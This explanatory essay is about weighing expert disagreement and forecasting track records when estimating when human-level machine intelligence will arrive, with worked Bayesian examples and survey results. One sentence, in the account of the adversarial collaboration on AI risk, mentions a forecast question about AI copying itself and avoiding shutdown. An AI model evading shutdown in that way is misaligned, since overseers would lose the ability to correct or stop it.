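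A comparison with religion makes this easier to accept. Sikh scholars probably know the arguments for and against Sikhism better than anyone else, but few outsiders would dismiss the opinions of everyone who hasn't studied those arguments.

This reasoning assumes that a sceptic has asked why the better-informed person disagrees with him, and many people never do. A reader who knows that someone has never considered this question can give much less weight to that person's refusal to change his mind.

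The other mistake is to attribute all the disagreement to temperament and then average the experts' views or defer to the majority. Trammell points out that a majority is only one party to the disagreement, so deferring to it still means taking a side. It also ignores whatever the dissenters have learned.

### How a dissenter came to hold the view

Most real disagreements mix differences in priors with differences in information. There is no generally accepted method for resolving differences in priors. Trammell argues that an onlooker can still learn from the differences in information, and he gives a numerical example.

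In a hypothetical population, half the people are sceptics, whose prior for some event is 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, whose prior is 1/2. Everyone knows this, and knows that one woman has researched the event. Her research had a 1/10 chance of justifying raising anyone's probability by 1/6, a 1/10 chance of justifying lowering it by 1/6, and an 8/10 chance of being uninformative. Afterwards she announces a probability of 1/2.

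She could have reached 1/2 in two ways. She may be a sceptic whose research raised her from 1/3, or an enthusiast whose research told her nothing. An ordinary observer reasons as follows:

1. The chance that she is a sceptic with encouraging research is 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20.
2. The chance that she is an enthusiast with uninformative research is 1/2 × 8/10, or 8/20.
3. The second explanation is eight times as likely as the first, so there is a 1/9 chance that her research was encouraging.
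4. The observer should raise his own probability by 1/9 × 1/6, which is 1/54, or about two percentage points.

Someone who remembers that she used to be a sceptic can rule out the second explanation, so he should raise his probability by the full 1/6. If he began as a sceptic himself, he goes from 1/3 to 1/2.

| What the observer knows | Observer who began at 1/3 | Observer who began at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
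| Only that she now says 1/2 | 35% | 52% |
| She began at 1/3 | 50% | 67% |
| She began at 1/2 | 33% | 50% |

The last row matters as much as the middle one. An observer who knows that she was always an enthusiast doesn't change his estimate, so it ends up slightly below those of other sceptics, who give her opinion some weight because her research might have been informative.

Trammell infers from this that an onlooker should move towards an unusual view if learning played a larger part in forming it than others would guess at first glance. If its holders started with the view, the onlooker should move away from it and towards everyone else's.

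The rule makes the early dissenters on AI timelines less impressive as a group. Legg told an interviewer in 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book, so a reader who gives full weight to both men's dates would be counting one source twice. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought until 2023 that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, then changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. The rule favours moving towards Hinton's current view, since he didn't begin with it.

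It isn't always clear where a view began. Marcus's doubts about neural networks go back to his research on how children learn language, decades before ChatGPT. He was already a sceptic in 2022, but he may have become one through that earlier research. In Trammell's argument, a prior is what a person believes before receiving any information, which nobody can observe. In practice, a reader can only ask whether the view came before or after the evidence now in dispute.

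The rule also works only if most people don't know where the view came from. Trammell raises this as an objection to applying his own argument to explosive economic growth driven by AI. A long report argues that such growth is plausible, and few people know that its author used to be less convinced. But investors could make a great deal of money by finding out why believers believe, so ignorance of those reasons is unlikely to explain a large gap that lasts for years. The same limitation applies to the history of Legg's or Hinton's views, because every other expert can look it up.

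People may also be quick to decide that their allies learned their views while their opponents always held theirs. Trammell says readers should grow more suspicious of themselves if they end up agreeing with their own group on most controversial questions. He allows one innocent explanation, that some groups may be better at acquiring information. After a commenter on his essay listed several worries about the rule, Trammell accepted that if an idea is hard enough to apply, people might learn little from it in practice.

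### What ten years of persistence is worth

A sceptic's refusal to change their mind is evidence only if they might have changed it in other circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persuadable sceptic has a 10% chance each year of converting to short timelines if the early hypothesis is true, and a 4% chance if the late hypothesis is true, because hype or a misleading result might persuade them anyway.

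The likelihood ratio of early to late for a conversion is:

0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5

For a year without a conversion it is:

0.90 ÷ 0.96 = 0.94

A year in which a persuadable sceptic doesn't change their mind is almost no evidence, because it multiplies the odds of early arrival relative to late by about 0.94. If the years are independent, ten of them give a factor of about 0.52 (using the unrounded yearly figure), which roughly halves the odds.

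An expert who would never convert has a 0% chance of doing so under both hypotheses. Each year in which they don't convert therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and so do fifty such years combined.

A reader usually can't tell which kind of sceptic someone is. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, the ratio for ten quiet years is 0.81, which is weaker evidence than the 0.52 for a sceptic who is certainly persuadable. The quiet years also make it more likely that the sceptic is immovable. After ten of them, the chance that the sceptic is persuadable has fallen from 50% to 40% if the late hypothesis is true, and to 26% if the early one is.

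The next table applies these numbers to the running example. It uses another invented figure, a 7% chance each year that a persuadable sceptic converts under the middle hypothesis. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| What the reader observes | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (prior) | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| A sceptic converts in the first year | 32% | 39% | 29% |
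| A persuadable sceptic doesn't convert in ten years | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| A sceptic of unknown kind doesn't convert in ten years | 18% | 34% | 49% |
| A sceptic who would never convert doesn't convert in ten years | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| A sceptic converts in the eleventh year | 23% | 39% | 39% |

In this model, a lifelong sceptic's conversion (the bottom row) is weaker evidence for early arrival than the conversion of someone who has doubted for a few months. This may be surprising, because the lifelong sceptic's conversion usually makes a stronger impression. But it also shows that the sceptic was persuadable, so the ten quiet years count in full against early arrival, and the whole history has a ratio of only 0.52 × 2.5, or about 1.3.

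The usual impression would be right if the signs of early arrival appeared only near the end. Suppose the yearly chance of conversion was 4% under both hypotheses for the first ten years, then rose to 20% under the early one. Ten years without a conversion would not favour either hypothesis, and a conversion in the eleventh would have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of early arrival. This seems closer to the truth for AI, since a sceptic in 2016 had few ways to tell whether HLMI would arrive in 2030 or 2060. It therefore makes sense to look mainly at what sceptics have done in the last few years.

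How much weight to give an expert's change of mind also depends on what caused it. Hinton changed his mind as the language models of 2022 and 2023 came out, so someone who had already shortened their timeline because of those models should shorten it only a little more in response to him.

The same method works for people who have long expected early arrival. If such a person has a 3% chance of giving up the view each year when it is right and a 6% chance when it is wrong, ten years of persistence favour early arrival by a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. That ratio is too high for Kurzweil, who has had little occasion to give up his view because the date he named in 1999, 2029, has not yet passed. If computers have clearly failed his test by 2030, we would learn more about him from his reaction then than from the previous thirty years.

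Today's best-known sceptics are also a biased sample, because anyone who converted is no longer among them. Those who are left have all persisted, and would have done so whether HLMI were near or far. A list drawn up in advance avoids this problem. Of 20 persuadable sceptics named ten years ago, the invented rates predict that about 7 would remain sceptical if the early hypothesis is true and about 13 if the late one is. If exactly 10 remained and all 20 had decided independently, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which is almost no evidence, even though each of the 10 had been consistent for a decade. Real sceptics respond to the same news, so the correct ratio would probably be even closer to 1.

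### An attempt to bring two camps together

Experts might keep disagreeing simply because the two sides never listened to each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project was about AI risk, not timelines. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

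The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 with 11 people in each camp. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier tournament. The "concerned" camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with a member of the other camp, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for events that would change their minds.

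| Camp | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' forecasts hardly changed. Their median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other camp. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and they would have seen that response without joining the project.

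Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

1. The camps had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments. The study found moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, members of each camp could state the other's best arguments in much the same way as the other camp did.
2. The camps expected different things by 2030. This explained little. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.
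3. The camps expected different things in the longer term. The evidence for this was substantial. Over the next thousand years, the concerned camp gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned camp put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries.
4. The camps had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants trusted such arguments more and thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to AI.

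Some answers under the third heading come close to a timeline. Both camps thought that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned camp's was 88%. But the camps differed by four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

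They disagreed more sharply about the economy. The concerned camp's median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics. The concerned camp's lowest answer was higher than the sceptics' highest.

The study also suggests which of Aumann's assumptions failed. For the median sceptic, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. For the concerned camp, the second most informative was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, had changed their minds. The median sceptic would have learned nothing from that. Participants treated their own side's changes of mind as a sign of new evidence but gave little or no credit to the other side's, so they evidently had no common knowledge that everyone was reasoning well. Rosenberg and colleagues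 also think the two camps began with different priors.

Experts whose estimates barely move may still be open-minded. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think their estimate has more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, a limit Carlsmith describes. Most open-minded sceptics who start at 0.1% would therefore never reach 1%.

A reader also can't find out how persuadable people are just by asking them. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would not change their forecasts much, but several later lowered their forecasts because of attention from policymakers. Anyone who replaced the invented 10% and 4% with dissenters' own estimates could be badly wrong.

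The main objection to the study is that the organisers chose the two camps because they disagreed. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took the result as a strong sign that the arguments for AI risk are weak, since they had failed to persuade smart people with good records. Another replied that failing to convince superforecasters picked for their scepticism is very different from failing to convince ones picked at random. The first commenter answered that the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had not been chosen for their views on AI, and they had not changed their minds much either.

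The choice of participants fully explains why the camps started so far apart. It can also explain some of the lack of movement, because the sceptics had already heard many of the arguments in the tournament and remained below 1%. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical camp still thought the result was informative, because the sceptics could have risen by a few points as the discussion exposed gaps in their thinking, but did not. With 11 people in each camp, the result supports the modest claim that two months of good discussion may leave committed people roughly where they were.

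Researchers in other fields also rarely give up their theories in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The figures leave out anyone who abandoned a project, so they probably overstate the method's success. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

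The two camps would probably have failed to converge whether HLMI was near or far, so their failure to converge deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about its date. Their forecasts may prove more useful. Most of the questions have deadlines in 2030, and the participants recorded in advance how they expected to revise their forecasts if the events happened. If someone then doesn't revise their forecast as they expected to, and has no new reason, that is some evidence that they are among the sceptics or believers whose unchanged views carry no information about the date.

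## Weighing groups by their forecasting record

Nobody has a record of predicting when HLMI will arrive, but many forecasts about smaller advances in AI can now be checked. If one group's forecasts have been much more accurate than another's, its opinion about HLMI may deserve more weight. A reader first has to score the forecasts and decide how much of the difference is luck. It is harder to judge whether skill on those forecasts carries over to predicting a date that may be decades away.

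### The Brier score

To calculate a Brier score, count the outcome of each question as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast whether AI risks would rise during 2025 on OpenAI's published scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results, reports median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI systems acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three risk levels rose. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, mainly because of the 30% forecast. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no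 score because OpenAI dropped the category.

### When a difference in scores means something

Forecasting scores depend on how hard the questions are. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better) for his own predictions about AI. Someone who scored 0.18 on easier questions would not necessarily be a better forecaster, so groups' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions.

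The groups should also have answered at the same time. While people were still answering the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th out of the 138 who answered before the o3 announcement.

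Small differences between groups' forecasting records are often due to luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time.

Comparing two groups' forecasting records can take hundreds of questions. Suppose one group's Brier score is better by 0.02 in the long run, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The groups would have to answer about 400 unrelated questions before the expected gap was twice its standard error. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, since one good model can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once.

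### What happened to the 2016 milestones

In their 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific things, such as fold laundry or write simple Python code. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had done 10 of them by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, so they were about right on the overall pace.

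The researchers were less good at telling which milestones would come first. A person who gave all 32 the same 30% chance would have scored about 0.215, almost as well as they did. The researchers had some knowledge of the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. But this knowledge only slightly more than offset the penalty for giving low probabilities to milestones that happened.

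Levermore's method was also a little harsh. He had only the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each milestone, so he recorded any probability between 10% and 50% as 10%. Six of the milestones recorded this way came true, and they account for about 70% of the total error.

The writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts. He agreed with Levermore about the ten successes and added an eleventh, high-school essays. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six too late. He found this impressive until he looked at the answers from 2022, when AI Impacts repeated the questions with a mostly new group of researchers.

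Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 group expected. None could yet have been late, because Alexander was writing in 2023 and the group's earliest predicted date was 2024. But the group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Well-calibrated forecasts would produce about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Some milestones had already been met before the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the group expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the group had thought were four to ten years away.

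Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, whatever year it is. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about halfway between predicting the same date and predicting the same number of years ahead. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck, because the tasks that sounded five to ten years away happened to be about that far off. Anyone who weights AI researchers' forecasts by the 2016 results should also include the 2022 results.

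### Forecasts made since 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI achieved.

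| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the four results gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. This is strong evidence only if the four outcomes are unrelated, and all four happened because language models improved faster than expected. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios.

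The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are included. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the differences among the tournament's groups were not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

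More recent forecasts by the LEAP panel have also been too low. In late 2025, panellists predicted AI's best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025. That score counts under the question's rules, so the 2026 forecast was certain to be too low.

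The size of the error is less clear, because the problem set was small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. When the panel answered, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that scores 33% on 15 problems could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey did better. AI Digest recruited its 421 forecasters mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI reports.

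| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
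| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They came very close on two of the five benchmarks, and were somewhat too high on one and too low on two. They were much less accurate on revenue and public concern.

### The dispute over superforecasters

People who trust superforecasters on AI point first to their record in politics and economics. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Supporters add that nobody has a proven record on everything that affects the date of HLMI, including investment, regulation, the supply of computer chips and algorithms. Knowing how to train a model may not help much to predict most of these.

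Critics reply that a good forecasting record justifies trust only in the field where it was earned, and that the superforecasters' record on AI is poor. Besides the 2022 tournament, they can also cite an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recounts that both AI researchers and superforecasters in the experiment greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH after 2021. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar ranking over 18 months of later progress, with superforecasters and the public underestimating AI the most and AI experts doing better.

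Both sides accept that these errors happened but disagree about what caused them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two explanations. Some experts see nothing wrong with the superforecasters' methods. Good forecasters sometimes miss, and because AI abilities tend to rise together, the errors of 2022–2026 may reflect one piece of bad luck rather than many. Others think the usual method fails for AI. Superforecasters typically start with how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the case at hand. People who reasoned from a general theory, such as that AI improves regularly as developers use more computing power, have done better on AI, though this approach usually does worse on other subjects.

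The record of AI forecasting systems is one piece of evidence for the second explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that these systems predict general events about as well as superforecasters, and Astral Codex Ten adds that the best of them have also underestimated AI progress. Since human and AI forecasters have very different backgrounds, a shared method could be causing their shared error, although the AI systems may simply have absorbed human forecasters' opinions.

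Superforecasters were too low in 2021 and again in 2022, after they had seen the first result and could have corrected for it. That also makes bad luck a less likely explanation. But the error may be shrinking. The Forecasting Research Institute found that on the LEAP panel in 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. It would be a mistake to penalize forecasters for their 2022 record if they have since changed their views.

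Overall, the evidence favours AI experts over superforecasters on how fast benchmark scores will rise over the next few years. But the experts gave what happened in the 2022 tournament an average chance of only about one in four, so the evidence doesn't show that they are good at this. We can also infer little from it about dates after the 2030s.

### From next year's benchmarks to the date of HLMI

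Respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The AI Futures Project says this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030. This inference can be tested with the survey's own data. If accuracy on next year's benchmarks showed who was right about HLMI, people who expected it by 2030 should have scored differently from those who expected it later.

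Forecasters with earlier and later dates for HLMI scored about the same on the benchmark questions. Those with earlier dates averaged −0.014 and those with later dates averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. A gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time, so the scores give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views. The test covers only a narrow range of opinion, since 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040 and almost nobody in the survey held the late hypothesis.

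Two people can agree on every benchmark score for the next year and still differ by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they can disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how closely benchmark scores track progress towards replacing human workers. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A high score doesn't establish that AI can do that research, and it is even weaker evidence about the physical work that HLMI includes.

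The revenue forecasts show that the same people can be right about test scores and wrong about their economic effects. Many forecasters assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the answer only 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

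Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. The revenue result goes against this view, because revenue was higher than even a group with short timelines expected. The same group overestimated public concern, and its answers on OpenAI's risk levels were mixed. The group forecast benchmarks well, but its errors about AI's effects were not consistent, so a reader could not correct them by moving every forecast in one direction.

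In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-run views to trust. The tournament is only an indirect test for timelines because those views were about risk, but dates depend on similar long chains of events.

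Direct evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good over the long term and found none. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study, of forecasts over 25 years. Hadshar cautions in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that superforecasters keep their advantage in technical fields, over long periods or when events have no close precedent. All three conditions apply to forecasts of HLMI.

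The next useful test comes in 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave 9%, but only five of them answered.

For now, a group's record of forecasting benchmark results is more relevant to the early hypothesis than to the others. HLMI by the end of 2031 would require very fast progress within a few years, so forecasters who keep underestimating progress over the next year or two have probably set its chances too low. Whether HLMI arrives in 2040 or 2070 depends more on obstacles that today's benchmarks don't measure.

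### How a permanent optimist can look skilled

A person who always predicts fast progress will score well whenever progress is fast. In an invented example, AI reaches 75% of proposed milestones in fast periods and 25% in slow ones. An optimist gives every milestone an 80% chance, and a pessimist gives every milestone 20%. A third forecaster notices which kind of period it is and answers 75% or 25% accordingly.

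| Forecaster | Brier score in a fast period | Brier score in a slow period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent optimist | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Permanent pessimist | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Forecaster who adapts | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In a period of fast AI progress, an optimist's forecasting record looks almost the same as that of a forecaster who pays attention. Adding more questions from the same period doesn't help tell them apart, because the optimist would do about as well on those too.

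Almost all the resolved forecasts about modern AI come from a period of fast progress. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Their forecasts were useful over those 18 months, but we can't tell from this record whether the leaders would have predicted a slowdown if one had been coming.

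Forecasts about technologies that progressed slowly can help separate optimism from skill. In the tournament's questions on climate technology, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

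Even when progress is fast, the most aggressive forecasts can be wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as their scenario had predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging the results gave figures as high as 84%. But all the figures are below 100%, so the result is evidence against the fastest forecasts as well as the slowest.

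### Choosing the weights

The following procedure turns a record into a weight. It uses the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, along with some invented numbers.

1. Choose the questions before looking at anyone's score. Include every question about AI with a clear answer, especially those on which progress was slow, and score a simple trend line alongside the groups.
2. Compare the groups' median forecasts on the same questions from the same date. In the tournament, this gives a likelihood ratio of 65 in favour of the AI experts if the questions are independent.
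3. Allow for shared causes. If the correlation between the four results is 0.7 (an invented figure), the formula for the effective number of experts, applied to questions, gives about 1.3 independent questions. The ratio falls to about 3.8. A reader who began by trusting the groups equally would give the AI experts a weight of 79%.
4. Allow for imperfect transfer. Suppose there is a 20% chance (also invented) that accuracy on benchmarks carries over to arrival dates. If it doesn't, the groups deserve equal weight, so the experts' weight falls to about 56%.
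5. Check how much the weight matters. In 2022 the AI experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 33%. Weights of 79% and 21% give 41%, but after the allowance for transfer the answer is 35%.

With these numbers, the record changes the combined forecast by only two percentage points. A reader who uses likelihoods can be equally cautious by making a group's rows differ from each other only slightly more when its record is good.

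The method a person used to make a forecast may also deserve some weight. Brundage's forecasts were better where he knew the subject or could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts. A reader might therefore trust one group on computing costs and another on regulation, instead of giving each group a single overall weight.

Readers should set the weights before they see which group shares their view. Someone who expects HLMI soon can point to the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, while someone who expects it late can point to the superforecasters' record in geopolitics, the climate questions, or the slightly better scores of the people with later dates in 2025. If two groups were equally skilled and a reader could choose among five unrelated ways to compare them, there is a 97% chance that at least one would favour the group the reader already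 preferred. Readers who have already seen the forecasts can imagine the two groups' dates swapped and ask whether they would still choose the same weights.

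## Setting the size of the update

A reader of AI forecasts already knows some of what the experts know. She and the experts have both watched AI systems score higher on tests and companies spend more on chips, and the experts base their forecasts partly on those trends. If the reader uses the trends to form her prior and then treats the experts' opinions as entirely new evidence, she counts the trends twice.

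### Evidence that the reader and the experts share

Once a reader has taken the public trends into account, expert opinion can still add two things. Experts may have information she lacks, such as test results from unreleased models, and they may draw better conclusions from the information everyone has. To measure only this contribution, she has to ask how probable the opinions are given both the hypothesis and the shared evidence:

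posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the shared evidence × likelihood ratio of the opinions, given the shared evidence

In this invented example, a reader compares only the early and late hypotheses. Before looking at any trends, she thinks the late one is twice as likely.

| Event | Probability if early | Probability if late |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast | 80% | 40% |
| Most experts shorten their timelines, if progress is fast | 90% | 80% |
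| Most experts shorten their timelines, if progress is slow | 30% | 20% |

She sees that progress is fast, which doubles the odds of early arrival and makes the two hypotheses equally probable. She then learns that most experts have shortened their timelines. Given fast progress, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so her probability of early arrival rises from 50% to 53%.

If she forgot that she had already counted the trend, she would use the overall probability that experts shorten their timelines. That probability is 78% if HLMI arrives early and 44% if it arrives late. The ratio is about 1.8, so she would end at 64%. Most of that increase would come from counting the same fast progress twice.

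Evidence that a reader shares with the experts can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a reader thinks that the progress of the past two years should have moved researchers' dates ten years earlier, and a new survey shows that they moved only five. The shift is evidence for early arrival to someone who hasn't followed AI, but it may be evidence for later arrival to this reader, because the researchers may know of obstacles she has overlooked.

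Before opening a survey, a reader can write down the date that well-informed people would probably give based on the public evidence. The difference between that guess and the survey's result is the new information for the reader.

Sometimes the reader has evidence that the experts lacked, such as how AI has progressed since they answered a survey. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for such cases. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding:

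P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P is your probability, P′ is the adviser's and X is your extra information. Elga calls an adviser you treat this way a guru. He thinks few people deserve this much trust, since anyone would stop trusting a forecaster who predicted that it would rain eggplants. But the rule explains why it makes sense to adjust an old survey's results for later events.

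### Finishing the running example

Ideally, the reader would rewrite the likelihood tables so that every entry accounted for the shared evidence. This would mean estimating what researchers would say under each hypothesis given exactly the trends we have seen, and that is very hard to imagine for a world where HLMI is a century away.

A rough alternative is to raise each likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 treats the opinions as completely new evidence, and a power of 0 ignores them. With a power of 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes 2.

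Under weak tracking, the invented likelihoods of a split among researchers were 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35 for the early, middle and late hypotheses. Their square roots are 0.742, 0.742 and 0.592. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.148, 0.260 and 0.266, which add up to 0.674, so the early hypothesis ends with a probability of 0.148 ÷ 0.674, or 22%. Strong tracking differs only in giving a split a likelihood of 0.28 if HLMI arrives early, and the early hypothesis then ends at 17%.

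| After observing a split | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented prior | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Weak tracking, no discount | 24% | 42% | 34% |
| Weak tracking, power of 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Strong tracking, no discount | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| Strong tracking, power of 0.5 | 17% | 41% | 42% |

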